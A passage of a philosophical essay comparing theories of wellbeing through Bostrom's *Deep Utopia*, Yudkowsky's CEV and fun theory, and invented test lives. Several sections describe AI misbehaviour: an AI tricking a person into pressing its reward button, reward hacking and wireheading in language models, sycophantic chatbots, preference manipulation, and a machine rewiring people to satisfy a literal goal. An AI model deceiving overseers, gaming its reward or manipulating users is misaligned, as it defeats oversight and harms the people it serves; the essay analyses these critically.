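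Bostrom then offers his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Chace explains that such a purpose absorbs much of a person's time and energy and lies beyond her mundane life, although Chace credits the idea to Metz. On this theory, loving the good can be one route to a meaningful life. This condition is in a sense objective, because a drug that makes someone feel devoted to the good does not ensure that what she loves is good.

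However, the condition applies to meaning, and a meaningful life may go badly for the person who leads it, as when a doctor dies miserably while stopping an epidemic. Hammerton reports that Bostrom thinks utopian lives might lack some meaning but be rich enough in pleasure and beauty to make up for it. So Bostrom treats meaning as one thing that can make a life better, not as a requirement for pleasure to have value.

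### A fortune for a room heater

*Deep Utopia* also contains a story about benefiting something that has no feelings or desires, a cheap room heater called ThermoRex. Its owner, the richest man in the world, leaves his whole fortune to a foundation for the heater's benefit. He explains that the heater improved his life, while everyone around him was ungracious. The trustees have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend but don't know what would be good for a heater.

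Hedonism and desire theories imply that nothing can benefit the heater, because it feels nothing and wants nothing. A perfectionist might propose that a heater does well when it heats well, so regular servicing would be good for it, but few people would take this literally.

The trustees get around the problem by connecting the heater to an AI, which gradually makes it conscious and then superintelligent, perhaps even divine. The result is a being that can be well off, but the trustees may have replaced the heater rather than benefited it.

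At the end, in Alexander's retelling, a character asks what the trustees should have done if the heater had asked them, soon after they connected the AI, to disconnect it so that it could remain a heater. A hedonist who expected the heater to have a blissful future would think it would lose a great deal if they agreed. On an informed-desire theory, the request should count only if the heater would still make it after understanding what it was giving up, and understanding that might require the upgrade it wants to refuse. The superintelligent ThermoRex would presumably be glad that the trustees had ignored the request, but someone who had taken Heathwood's complacency pill would be glad too, so its gladness doesn't settle whether they acted in the heater's interest.

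Alexander found the lesson fairly obvious but did not spell it out. It is probably that people may be in the heater's position when they turn down forms of happiness they cannot yet imagine. That would fit Bostrom's remark about sceptics who have never sampled the pleasure on offer. But the story ends with a question, and a reader who thinks the trustees should respect the request can also learn from it.

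Arena Magazine complains that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare at technological maturity, though the heater is a partial exception. In the interview, Bostrom said the future should also go well for animals and for any digital minds that matter morally. He had left this problem out of the book to ask what comes after people solve it.

### What the critics found missing

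In his review on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom has asked his question on behalf of people much like himself, whom Hanson describes as left-leaning academics in rich Western countries. He finds little in the book about honour, enjoying the grief of defeated enemies, or having a vast number of descendants. He also expects the values of future cultures to change at least as much as their technology.

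How serious this problem is depends on the theory of wellbeing. If wellbeing is getting what you would want on reflection, a conqueror may need a very different utopia, and we learn little about it from five sources that appeal to Bostrom's readers. An objective-list theorist can reply that the conqueror is wrong about what is good for him, but she must then explain why her list is not just a record of her own upbringing. Bostrom acknowledges this difficulty, at least in discussing AI companions, when he says it is hard to form an opinion that reaches the "bedrock of value" and doesn't just reflect one's upbringing and personality.

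A reviewer on LessWrong agrees with Hanson that the book stays close to current values, and notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, which Bostrom mentions only briefly. If those cultures are right, the inhabitants might do best to lose interest in being needed. When a commenter asked how Bostrom thinks people should use the power to engineer away sadness, the reviewer recalled no clear advice, only a presumption that they would use it wisely. This gap is significant because people who can remove any dissatisfaction by changing either the world or themselves need a theory of wellbeing to decide which to change.

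Agatonović (2025), in *Humanology*, argues that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and value in human life are tied to work. Work has long been a way for people to realise themselves, and autonomous machines would take it away. Bostrom's supporters could answer that golf and music also develop people's abilities. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, describes a common reply of this sort, that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. But if baking bread is valuable partly because people are hungry, a baking competition where no one is hungry will not replace it. To replace it, Bostrom would need the fifth source to supply enough real purposes for everyone.

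Bostrom suggests that immense pleasure may compensate the inhabitants for losing every chance to be useful. Hammerton's main philosophical objection is that Bostrom doesn't say how much usefulness a given amount of pleasure is worth, so we cannot tell whether the compensation is sufficient. Hammerton acknowledges that Bostrom might reply that he never meant to write a technical work on value.

### A pluralist theory or a survey

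We could read Bostrom's five sources as a pluralist theory in which pleasure is the largest single part of a good life and understanding, activity, purpose and relationships each add something more. His phrase "the most important single thing" supports this reading, as does the way he adds elements one at a time and judges that the total has improved. He doesn't say, as many hybrid theorists would, that pleasure counts for less when it lacks a worthy object.

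Alternatively, the five sources could survey what different people might accept. Alexander reads the middle of the book roughly this way. He describes a series of solutions for readers with increasingly strict standards of "cheating". One reader is satisfied if she can appreciate art, another wants the possibility of failure, and a third wants to make a difference to somebody. The conditional phrasing and the fictional lectures fit this reading. Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia* observes that the structure lets Bostrom keep some distance from his ideas and attack them from several sides. In the interview, Bostrom said that the book does not consist of a thesis and an argument for it. He hopes it will prepare people who one day have to decide what sort of future they want.

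When Greenberg asked about his ethical views, Bostrom said that he found labels confining and described his moral parliament, in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable one thinks it is. The model is about moral theories, but it may also explain why someone unsure about wellbeing might end up with a list like his. In a solved world, bliss is easy to provide, so the hedonist's delegates can have it with the others giving up little. Delegates who care about knowledge or friendship can then ask for those as well. The resulting list would look pluralist even though no delegate held a pluralist theory.

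The survey reading fits the book better. The pluralist reading fits some of what Bostrom says in his own voice, though he hedges even there with "might" and "perhaps". He is more definite when he compares wellbeing with a different kind of value. In a footnote quoted in the LessWrong review, he imagines aliens who would rather preserve humanity's murderers and despots as part of Earth's natural splendour than replace them with healthy, happy people living in peace. He calls this "appallingly callous". One reader replied that such a replacement would be bad from a human point of view. The footnote does not help us choose between theories of wellbeing, because healthy, happy people at peace do well on nearly all of them.

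If Bostrom is a pluralist, the electrode makes its user a wirehead because it leaves out several things that make a life good, though it gives her a great deal of what may be the most important one. So she could be a wirehead and still be better off than anyone alive today. A nurse who took the drug that made her feel indispensable would gain a pleasant feeling but still lack a purpose.

If *Deep Utopia* is a survey, it gives no single answer to what is good for its inhabitants. A reader who cares only about pleasure will think a life of pleasure from a brain electrode lacks nothing. One who values natural purposes may find even a lifetime of golf unsatisfying, because the game's goals are artificial. Bostrom does not reject either standard.

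## How the choice of theory decides what counts as wireheading

Readers of *Deep Utopia* can disagree about whether an electrode's bliss leaves anything out, and their disagreement follows from a short argument:

1. To call an intervention wireheading is to say that it raises a signal of wellbeing, such as pleasure or reported satisfaction, without raising wellbeing.
2. Theories differ on what wellbeing is.
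3. Some interventions raise what one theory counts as wellbeing but not what another counts.
4. So the same intervention can be wireheading on one theory and a benefit on another.

The argument needs the third premise because theories that define wellbeing differently could still agree about every case, as they mostly do in ordinary life.

The first premise sets a stricter test for wireheading than whether the electrode leaves out something good. Someone whose extra pleasure outweighed everything she had lost would not be a wirehead on this test. The stricter test is more useful for comparing theories, because applying it means working out whether she is better off than before under each theory.

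Whether wireheading harms someone depends on which theory of wellbeing is true, not on anyone's opinion. A blissful electrode user has lost nothing if hedonism is true, even if her friends pity her. If an objective-list theory is true, she may have lost a great deal, even if she is a convinced hedonist.

Whether a machine is wireheading depends on its designers' goal, much as the verdict for people depends on the theory of wellbeing. Stuart Armstrong (2019) illustrates this in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* with an AI that earns reward whenever a person presses a button to show that it is behaving well, so it tricks the person into pressing. This looks like a clear case of wireheading if the person is a tester, but if the person is a meddlesome government inspector whom the researchers want to press the button and go away, the same behavior gives the researchers what they want.

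### The search for a neutral definition

The most serious objection to this argument is that we can define wireheading without any theory of wellbeing. According to AISafety.info's *what is wireheading*, it happens when something stimulates an agent's reward mechanism directly, instead of the agent's goals being achieved in the world. We could check for direct stimulation without a theory of wellbeing, but the second part of the definition refers to the agent's goals. A man whose considered goal is to feel bliss achieves it as soon as the stimulation starts, so he is not a wirehead by this definition. A desire theorist would agree, but many objective-list theorists would not.

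Armstrong defines wireheading more carefully in *Defining AI wireheading*. On his definition, an agent wireheads when it manipulates some narrow channel that is supposed to measure a goal G, instead of moving towards G. He imagines an AI whose task is to increase air pressure. The AI is wireheading if it seizes the world's barometers and makes them read high, or if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has done something terrible, but it isn't wireheading, because it has really raised the pressure. Armstrong admits that there are borderline cases, since the domes could grow and merge until they covered the planet.

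To apply this definition to a person, we have to say what G is. An objective-list theorist can say that pleasure is a narrow channel that usually indicates friendship, achievement and other goods, and that the electrode has taken over this channel. For a hedonist, pleasure is the goal itself, so an electrode that increases it is like a machine that actually raises the pressure everywhere.

A critic might define wireheading without mentioning goals, as producing a feeling while bypassing its normal cause. This definition is neutral, because people with different theories of wellbeing could apply it and get the same answer, but it also counts pain relief as wireheading. The electrode fits the definition because it supplies pleasure without the things that normally cause it, such as food, company and success. A local anaesthetic fits too, because it stops the pain of dental work while the drill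 is still turning, yet the patient loses nothing by this. Someone who gets relief from pain in a leg amputated years ago even more clearly loses nothing, since there is no injury left to heal.

The critic could distinguish removing a bad feeling from manufacturing a good one, but a drug for depression might do the second. A man with severe depression might have loyal friends and work he believes in, but enjoy neither. If a drug restores his enjoyment, it does so by acting on his brain, because his circumstances were already good. Hedonists, desire theorists and hybrid theorists can all call this a benefit, and so can objective list theorists whose list includes happiness.

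The definition also misses cases that many people would want to include. The violinist who unknowingly plays to paid actors gets her pleasure in the normal way, by hearing applause. Chatbots that flatter their users are a milder, real example. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. When participants could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Over three weeks, users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions.

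These users felt understood because they had read sympathetic words, which is a normal cause of that feeling. An objective-list theorist will still ask whether anyone understood them. A hedonist will ask whether the comfort made up for enjoying other people less, and an informed-desire theorist will ask whether they would have wanted the flattery if they had known its effects. The results do not answer these questions, but they show that people can prefer a source of comfort that makes the rest of their social life less satisfying.

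### Evolved function as a standard

Biology might seem to provide a better neutral standard. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) describes sensations such as taste and pain as substitutes for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. These substitutes sometimes fail, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet, and evolution has gradually added others to correct them. Heylighen does not use this account to define wireheading, but a critic could use it to define wireheading as producing a good feeling without the gain in survival or reproduction that the feeling evolved to indicate.

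This standard has little to do with what is good for anyone. It would count a couple who enjoy sex while using contraception as wireheads. Yudkowsky observes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that the human brain does not make enjoyment of sex depend on whether it will lead to reproduction. Another essay on the Read the Sequences site compares evolved creatures to a screwdriver, whose designer had a purpose in mind that is not recorded in the screwdriver's atoms. Similarly, we can know why pleasure evolved without knowing what would make a person's life go well.

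The standard also allows things it should rule out. Suppose a machine gave people a burst of bliss at the birth of each child and took away all their other pleasures. Their bliss would match reproduction perfectly and so meet the standard, but few of them would be grateful, even those with many children.

The critic's best remaining option is to say that "wireheading" names only a mechanism, and that whether the mechanism harms anyone is a separate question. This is sensible for machines. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the word only for cases where a system interferes with how its reward is computed or observed. Wireheading is then one kind of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. Separating it from other kinds is useful because its remedy is to design the system so that it cannot control its own reward signal.

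But if we used the word this way for people, it would no longer be a criticism. Someone who complained that a superintelligence had wireheaded everybody would need a theory of wellbeing to explain why that was worse than giving everybody an anaesthetic at the dentist. Bypassing a normal cause is still a reason to look more closely at an intervention, since the normal causes of pleasure are often good for people too.

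### Four invented lives

An invented example, with invented numbers, makes the disagreements easier to compare. Ruth is a schoolteacher with a tolerable marriage, two close friends and a half-finished history of her town. Her present life scores 5 out of 10 for each of pleasure, fulfilment of informed desires, and goods on an objective list. A superintelligence could give her any of four other lives, and she would report being more satisfied in each.

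- **Life A:** She has an electrode that she would not choose if she were informed.
- **Life B:** She lives in a simulation and never detects it.
- **Life C:** The machine rewrites her desires so that they are easy to satisfy.
- **Life D:** She has the same electrode as in Life A, but chooses it with full information. This requires her to have had different values from the start.

Life A scores 10 for pleasure, 2 for informed desires and 1 for listed goods. Life B scores 8, 3 and 3 on the same measures. Life C scores 7 for pleasure and 2 for listed goods, but its desire score is 1 by her earlier desires and 10 by her later ones. Life D scores 10 for pleasure, 9 for informed desires and 1 for listed goods.

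We can call a life wireheaded on a given theory if it scores below 5, because her wellbeing has then fallen even though she reports more satisfaction. A hybrid theory also needs a rule for combining enjoyment with worth. The strict version in the table uses the lower of the scores for pleasure and listed goods.

| Theory | Life A | Life B | Life C | Life D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 10 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
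| Informed desire, judged by earlier desires | 2, wireheaded | 3, wireheaded | 1, wireheaded | 9 |
| Informed desire, judged by later desires | 2, wireheaded | 3, wireheaded | 10 | 9 |
| Objective list | 1, wireheaded | 3, wireheaded | 2, wireheaded | 1, wireheaded |
| Strict hybrid | 1, wireheaded | 3, wireheaded | 2, wireheaded | 1, wireheaded |

The hedonist thinks Ruth is better off in Life A, because her pleasure has doubled and the hedonist counts only pleasure. Everyone else disagrees, because she no longer teaches, sees her friends or works on her book.

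Life B resembles life in Yudkowsky's holodeck. The desire theorist and the list theorist both give it 3. The desire theorist scores it low because Ruth wanted to teach real children, and the children in the simulation are not real. The list theorist does so because she has no real pupils or friends, whether or not she wanted them. The score is above zero because some of what she does there could be real, such as proving a theorem. If her informed wish had been only for the experience of teaching, her desire score would rise but her list score would stay at 3.

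Desire theorists disagree about Life C because the verdict depends on whether her earlier or later desires count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's state of mind, θ, determines how she scores each of the AI's actions, and those actions can change θ. Their example is Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories but would always want to see them if he became a believer. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences. Each later one scores +100 by his new preferences, so the total score for three exposures is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

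A system that adds up the scores Bob would give at each step will therefore convert him to conspiracy theories if it plans more than two steps ahead, while a system that always uses his initial preferences will not. But if Bob believed in conspiracy theories to begin with, the second system would keep showing them to him forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical, sometimes to the point where the AI should do nothing. They also point out that the same mathematics fits a story in which the influence seems welcome. So a desire theorist cannot tell from the pattern of Ruth's scores in Life C whether the machine has manipulated her or helped her grow. The theorist also needs a view about which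 ways of changing someone's mind are legitimate.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that an AI has induced from the flourishing that comes with an informed commitment, which the person endorses on reflection and can still revise. Ruth's new desires in Life C would fail this standard if the machine had made her unable to question them. Life D might fail it too, because although she chose the electrode with full information, permanent bliss might leave her unable to reconsider.

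The desire theorist and the list theorist disagree most clearly about Life D. Ruth has the same electrode, bliss and score for listed goods as in Life A, and only her informed desires are different. The desire theorist therefore considers Life A a disaster and Life D close to ideal, while the list theorist rates the two lives the same.

A list theorist can include pleasure on the list and still reach the same verdict on Life D. Fletcher's list has six goods, including pleasure and happiness. If the six count equally, a life that scores 10 on those two and 0 on the other four averages about 3.3, which is still below 5.

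The strict hybrid gives the same scores as the list because pleasure is never the lower score in these four lives. The two theories would disagree about a life full of worthwhile things that the person did not enjoy, but wireheading usually produces enjoyment without worthwhile things. A looser hybrid could give some credit to pleasure alone, for example by averaging the pleasure score with the strict hybrid score. Lives A, B and D would then score 5.5 and Life C 4.5, so only Life C would count as wireheaded. To count all four as wireheaded, a hybrid theory would have to give pleasure alone less than 40% of the weight.

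### What a powerful optimiser would do with a simple theory

Ruth's machine could rewrite her desires, but it could also do other things. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a sufficiently powerful machine with a simple theory of value as its goal would probably choose rewiring. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that has enormous power, takes its instructions literally, and will enforce whatever moral principles someone gives it throughout the universe.

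Suppose a machine is instructed to maximise human pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm cite research suggesting that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. The machine could add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel. It could also alter their brains so that one easily supplied experience, such as lying still on the ground, received the maximum. It would then not need to build a world with many different things to enjoy.

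The machine could take a similar shortcut with desires. Muehlhauser and Helm are discussing desires that are actually fulfilled, so making people believe they had what they wanted would not be enough. But the machine could rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground, and then let them do it. This would be easier than building a utopia to suit people's present desires, because each person's desires are often inconsistent and different people's desires conflict, like those of Bostrom's rival yacht owners.

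This argument is most damaging to a desire theory that counts whatever people end up wanting, because the people on the ground are doing extremely well by that standard. An informed-desire theory based on their desires before the change can count the result as bad, and Muehlhauser and Helm favour theories of this kind. They admit that these theories also have problems. For example, a machine might not be able to work out people's extrapolated values without doing unacceptable harm.

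Hedonism faces a different difficulty, because the machine has given people exactly what a hedonist thinks is good for them. The objection therefore has to rest on how horrible the outcome seems. Muehlhauser and Helm take this reaction as evidence that we value more than pleasure. Silverstein could agree and still deny that the other things we value are good for us.

Some of their other scenarios depend on more than a theory of wellbeing. In one, the machine fills the universe with tiny minds that each repeat a single moment of bliss. A hedonist can believe that these minds are well off without believing that anyone should create them. To believe that the machine should create them, she would also need a moral theory such as utilitarianism, under which it should produce as much wellbeing as possible.

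Muehlhauser and Helm do not test every theory, and they invite readers to try others. An objective list does better than hedonism in one respect, since no amount of rewiring Ruth alone can give her a real friend. But a machine that took a short list literally could provide the real examples of each good that were easiest to produce. It might pair people up, make them devoted to each other and teach them thousands of trivial facts about gravel. Requiring people to enjoy these goods would not help much, because the machine could make them love whatever was easiest to supply, as Peer loves his table legs. To exclude such lives, the theorist would have to specify how much depth and variety a good life needs, and the theory would no longer be simple.

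Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objects that the Golem Genie's literalness makes no sense in a superintelligence. A machine clever enough to overpower humanity would know that its reasoning could go wrong. If its programmers protested that a dopamine drip was not what they meant by happiness, it should treat their protest as evidence of a mistake. Yudkowsky had suggested that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire them until they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that was supposed to check with its programmers first would rewire them before checking.

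Language models give some support to Loosemore's side. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values from their training text, although nobody could write all those values down as explicit rules. A model trained this way can probably predict that most people would not consider leaving everyone lying on the ground a success.

But these replies concern whether a machine would misunderstand its instructions. Suppose its programmers are convinced hedonists who have thought carefully about the people on the ground. The machine asks them first, as Loosemore recommends, and they approve the plan. It can then rewire everyone without misunderstanding anything, and any mistake is in the programmers' theory of wellbeing.

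### When a list condemns too much

A designer who feared this outcome might give the machine a long list of goods and tell it to prevent any life that scored badly. The machine might then make the opposite error and prevent lives that people are right to choose, because each good added to the list is another way for a contented person to fall short.

A woman with a few weeks to live and severe pain might ask for drugs that keep her comfortable but drowsy. She would feel better and say she was satisfied, but she would talk to her family less and not finish the book she was reading. If her score for listed goods fell from 3 to 2, she would count as a wirehead under the test we applied to Ruth, though most people would think she had chosen well.

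The list theorist can reasonably answer by adding freedom from pain to the list and weighting it heavily, but she must then decide how heavily. If she asks what people in the woman's position want once they understand their options, she is using informed desires at least as evidence of what is good for them. If she ignores their wishes, she risks getting the weight wrong for the people with the most at stake.

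In *Positive Alignment*, Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues argue that AI should actively help people flourish, but they worry about this kind of paternalism. They distinguish guidance that people have authorised, to help them act on their own higher goals, from goals that others impose on them. They decline to choose between hedonic, desire, objective-list and perfectionist theories because they think the different goods support one another. For example, virtues can help people achieve things, which brings satisfaction and then happiness.

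That may be a good description of Ruth's present life. But in Life D the electrode has separated these goods, and without choosing a theory, a machine could not determine whether she had gained 5 points or lost 4. It could leave the decision to Ruth. A desire theorist would be confident that this was best for her, while a list theorist might agree that she had the right to choose and still think she was ruining her life.

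## Whether any of the visions keeps to one theory

In Life D, a fully informed Ruth chooses the electrode. This case is a good test of whether an author keeps to one theory, because her choice is good for her on an informed-desire theory and bad for her on an objective-list theory. An author who calls it good for her in one passage and bad for her in another has changed theories.

### The same grounds or only the same verdicts

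An author's consistency can be stronger or weaker. He is consistent in grounds if he gives the same answer to the ground question throughout, so that whatever is good for people is always good for the same reason. He is consistent in verdicts if he never calls a life good for someone in one place and bad for her in another. A columnist who recommends friendship in May because people enjoy it, and in June because it perfects human nature, is consistent in verdicts but not in grounds. This causes no trouble until a reader has a friendship she doesn't enjoy, which the June reason may still support but the May reason doesn't.

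Yudkowsky sometimes resembles the columnist. In 2004 he guessed that a machine serving humanity's volition should set a few background rules for the world, simple enough for people to learn, and should not optimise every detail of their lives. He described such features as means to an end. In *Free to Optimize* he recommends much the same thing: a world with better rules that people can understand and use for their own purposes. But there he also values self-direction for its own sake.

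The essay's example is an AI whose goal is for you to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250 and leaves. If you had done nothing, it would have given you the whole million, so your effort made no difference to the total, even though you seem to have done nearly all the work. An AI that gave you a flat million whatever you did would have helped you far more, but every dollar you earned would add to your total. One of the essay's two imagined speakers prefers this second AI because it constrains his future less. He cares how he comes by his own success, though he wouldn't care who cured cancer as long as someone did.

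Self-direction can be both useful and good in itself, so the two works don't contradict each other. To find a contradiction, we need a case like Life D.

### Fun theory as a forecast

The simplest way to join CEV and fun theory is to read fun theory as Yudkowsky's guess about part of what extrapolated people would want. Both would then rest on a single informed-desire theory.

Much of what he wrote fits this reading. He bases fun theory on what readers would want on reflection. LessWrong's page on fun theory similarly says people can be expected to drop values they would reject on reflection, such as bloodlust, and keep those they would endorse. The speaker who prefers the second AI wants not to be steered too closely, and he says an AI must respect this because it is his wish, not because steering is bad for everyone.

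The difficulty is that the forecast could be wrong. If most people would choose permanent bliss once they understood it, the bliss would be good for them on this reading, and the essays' prediction would be wrong. In Life D, the forecast is wrong about Ruth by stipulation, so Yudkowsky would have to accept that the electrode is good for her, though he could still think that hardly anyone else is like her.

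He also gives reasons to doubt anyone's forecasts. In 2004 he was certain that something about a good future would horrify people today. He compared them to Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, where marriages between black and white people would have repelled even most abolitionists. In *31 Laws of Fun* he makes the same point about Benjamin Franklin, and advises authors to imagine a better world in which they would feel shocked and out of place. If he is right, a reader's horror at a planet of happy blobs is weak evidence that wiser people would reject it, though still some evidence, since most futures that would horrify us really are bad.

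If this reading is right, Yudkowsky was publishing his own speculations about what CEV would produce a few years after he had charged people on his mailing list for doing the same.

### Fun theory as a separate standard

Fun theory may instead describe what is worth enjoying regardless of what extrapolated people would want. The electrode would then be bad for Ruth even if extrapolated humanity voted for bliss. Such a vote would be a mistake, and extrapolation would not ultimately determine what is good for people.

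The best evidence for this comes from the comments on *Free to Optimize*. The philosopher Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky whether a person could have the same brain state in two situations but a different amount of fun in each. Yudkowsky said yes, if the girl he loves is real in one and an unconscious puppet in the other. He called fun theory "a moral theory about what should be fun", and said that a theory of value based on happy brain states alone would lead straight to wireheading. When a commenter objected that it makes no sense to say things morally ought to be fun, Yudkowsky replied that he meant exactly that, because people who can modify themselves will have to decide what to enjoy.

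The puppet doesn't settle which reading is right, since a desire theorist can object to it too. The words "should be fun" are better evidence, because they suggest that someone could modify herself to enjoy the wrong things. That would explain why Yudkowsky was horrified by Peer, who chose his own modifications and loved making table legs.

But the separate standard needs its own justification. Yudkowsky refuses to justify activity by saying that it is human nature, and he doesn't believe that values exist independently of minds. If the standard doesn't come from what Ruth would want, it presumably comes from what he or the rest of humanity would want for her.

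### What Yudkowsky would refuse to do

Four passages in the 2004 paper seem to support the separate standard, because in each Yudkowsky appears not to treat extrapolated wishes as final.

When someone asked whether his moral philosophy was simply to want what everyone else wants, he said no. He values other people getting what they want, among many other things. But he would decline to help with some wishes even if people held them coherently, and he thinks it proper for a CEV to decline too. He doesn't say which wishes. The remark is more about his ethics than his view of wellbeing, since someone can refuse to sell Ruth an electrode and still believe she would be better off with it.

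Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the machine acted and answer only yes or no. Even if whatever people would really want is good by definition, the judge would still have something to check, because the programmers may have built the machine badly and its prediction may be wrong. A judge who caught such a mistake would be testing the machine, not overruling humanity. Yudkowsky worries about giving the past a veto over the future, since a judge from 1800 might have been horrified by the America of 2000 and stopped it. That worry makes sense only if the judge's horror doesn't settle what is good.

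Yudkowsky goes further in another case, where the machine works properly but only 20% of people care about being nice. The other 80% would let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. He would let the programmers switch the process off, though not adjust it while it ran, and start again from something else, perhaps an idealised human with a push towards altruism. He suggests a limit of about three tries. The programmers would then be rejecting an accurate extrapolation because of what it contained.

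This is the paper's strongest evidence that extrapolated wishes are not his final standard. But it concerns cruelty to others, and Ruth's electrode hurts nobody else. He could reject the torturers' wishes for their victims' sake and still hold that each person's informed wishes determine what is good for that person.

Yudkowsky's remark that a CEV has "no moral authority" is weaker evidence against an informed-desire reading than it sounds. He lists several reasons he might disagree with the result: he might have missed an argument, the extrapolation might have gone wrong, or his own extrapolated volition might differ from humanity's. He adds that a decision made for a statistical aggregate may not be the best decision for any individual. An informed-desire theorist would say all of this, because she thinks a person's good depends on that person's own wishes and not on a vote.

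### Reflection or present values

Whether Yudkowsky's grounds are consistent depends partly on what he means by "right", which he and Ord debated in 2008. Ord suggested, as a summary of Yudkowsky's view, that "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation*.

Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3 on an ordinary calculator, it works out the sum of 2 and 3, and a faulty one can get this wrong. The other calculator works out what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so whatever it displays is correct, even 17. Yudkowsky thinks people who wonder what is right are like the ordinary calculator, because they aren't asking what they will end up deciding. They are asking something like how to save their people, how everyone can have more fun and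 how to get more control over their lives, along with about a thousand other things they could not write down.

Yudkowsky's view seems to fix "right" to a person's present values. Ord tested it with the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. He asked whether her "should" refers to her own pleasure or to everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's starting point includes the way she responds to arguments, so her "should" may well refer to everyone's pleasure. In her case, he reaches the same answer as Ord's summary.

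The remaining disagreement is about which changes of mind count. Yudkowsky accepts changes that come from learning a fact and rejects those that come from a drug, and he admits that this distinction is itself a moral judgement. Ord then asked about a person whose values change twice. She approves of the first change, and after it she approves of the second, but she would originally have hated the final result. Yudkowsky called that progress, and said that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of our civilisation. So present values can rule out some ways of changing a mind, but not the results of the permitted ways.

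The rule is harder to apply to a powerful machine. A commenter pointed out that an AI could change someone's values just by choosing which true facts to tell her. Yudkowsky agreed that he would trust some AIs to give him drugs but wouldn't trust others to tell him the truth. He proposed that the machine consider the arguments in many different orders and see how far the results agree.

Yudkowsky's rule is particularly hard to apply to a person who has sampled the electrode. She has learnt a fact, what the bliss is like, but she learnt it by having her brain acted on, as a drug would act on it. If she then wants more, we can't tell from the rule whether she has learnt something or lost her old standard.

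Some philosophers have compared Yudkowsky's view to "rigid designation", the idea that certain words refer to the same thing in every situation we can imagine. On that comparison, "right" still refers to what our actual values pick out even when we imagine having been raised to enjoy murder. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky says he doesn't see it that way. He argues that someone who thinks of geometry on hearing "numbers" has said nothing false, but has only attached the sound to a different subject. Arbital still reaches a similar result, because it ties "right" to each person's actual mind, not an imagined one.

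None of this lets Yudkowsky object to Life D on Ruth's behalf. Nobody has given her a pill, and extrapolating her actual mind leads to the electrode. He can object only by extrapolating his own mind and asking what he would want for her. Since Arbital gives each person a separate standard, Ruth could be right that the electrode answers her question even if Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't answer his.

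He therefore has to say whose standard decides what is good for Ruth. If hers does, he holds an informed-desire theory, and fun theory is a forecast that is wrong about her. If his does, CEV and fun theory can still share a basis, because both try to work out what we would value on reflection, CEV by machine and fun theory through human reasoning. But then what is good for Ruth would no longer depend on her wishes. The examples about Fred suggest that Ruth's standard decides, while the horror at Peer suggests that his does. He is fairly consistent about what makes things right, but he never settles what makes a life good for the person living it.

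### Bostrom's earlier books and letters

Bostrom has described bliss both as a promise and as a disaster. *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is written as a letter from the reader's possible future self, who urges the reader to work for longer life, better minds and greater wellbeing. The letter-writer praises pleasure lavishly and says that Utopia's inhabitants even sprinkle it in their tea. But they also have music, humour and mathematics, so we can't tell from the letter whether pleasure would be enough without them.

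*Superintelligence* (2014) treats the electrode as a failure. Bostrom imagines a machine that is given the goal of making people happy and puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. It might meet the goal even better by uploading their minds, recording a minute of drugged ecstasy and repeating it for ever. He calls this "perverse instantiation", which means achieving a goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who chose it.

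That definition depends on what the programmers meant. If they had been hedonists who wanted this outcome, the machine would have done what they meant, and Bostrom would need another objection. So the example doesn't conflict with his later remark that pleasure may be the most important single thing. The definition doesn't apply to Life D either, because Ruth gets exactly what she asked for.

*Superintelligence* also discusses CEV at length, as a way to avoid building today's moral mistakes into a machine. Bostrom observes that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. He compares CEV with telling the machine to do what is morally right, and with telling it to choose a morally permissible action that humanity's CEV would favour. These proposals differ only if people might want something wrong even on reflection. Bostrom therefore leaves open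 a gap between what is right and what people would want on reflection, which Yudkowsky tries to close on Arbital.

Bostrom need not have changed his view. On his page for *Deep Utopia*, he says that *Superintelligence* was about what might happen if AI development goes wrong, and that the new book is about what happens if it goes right. A machine that forces electrodes on people because of a badly chosen goal therefore fits the subject of the first book, while a person who chooses an electrode in a solved world fits that of the second.

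A change of question adequately explains why he treats bliss differently, but it is less clear that he had a settled view. His verdicts don't conflict, partly because he gives so few and hedges them, as when he says that pleasure "might" be the most important thing. On Life D, he could say that Ruth has a great deal of something very valuable without saying whether it makes up for what she lacks.

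### A reason not to choose

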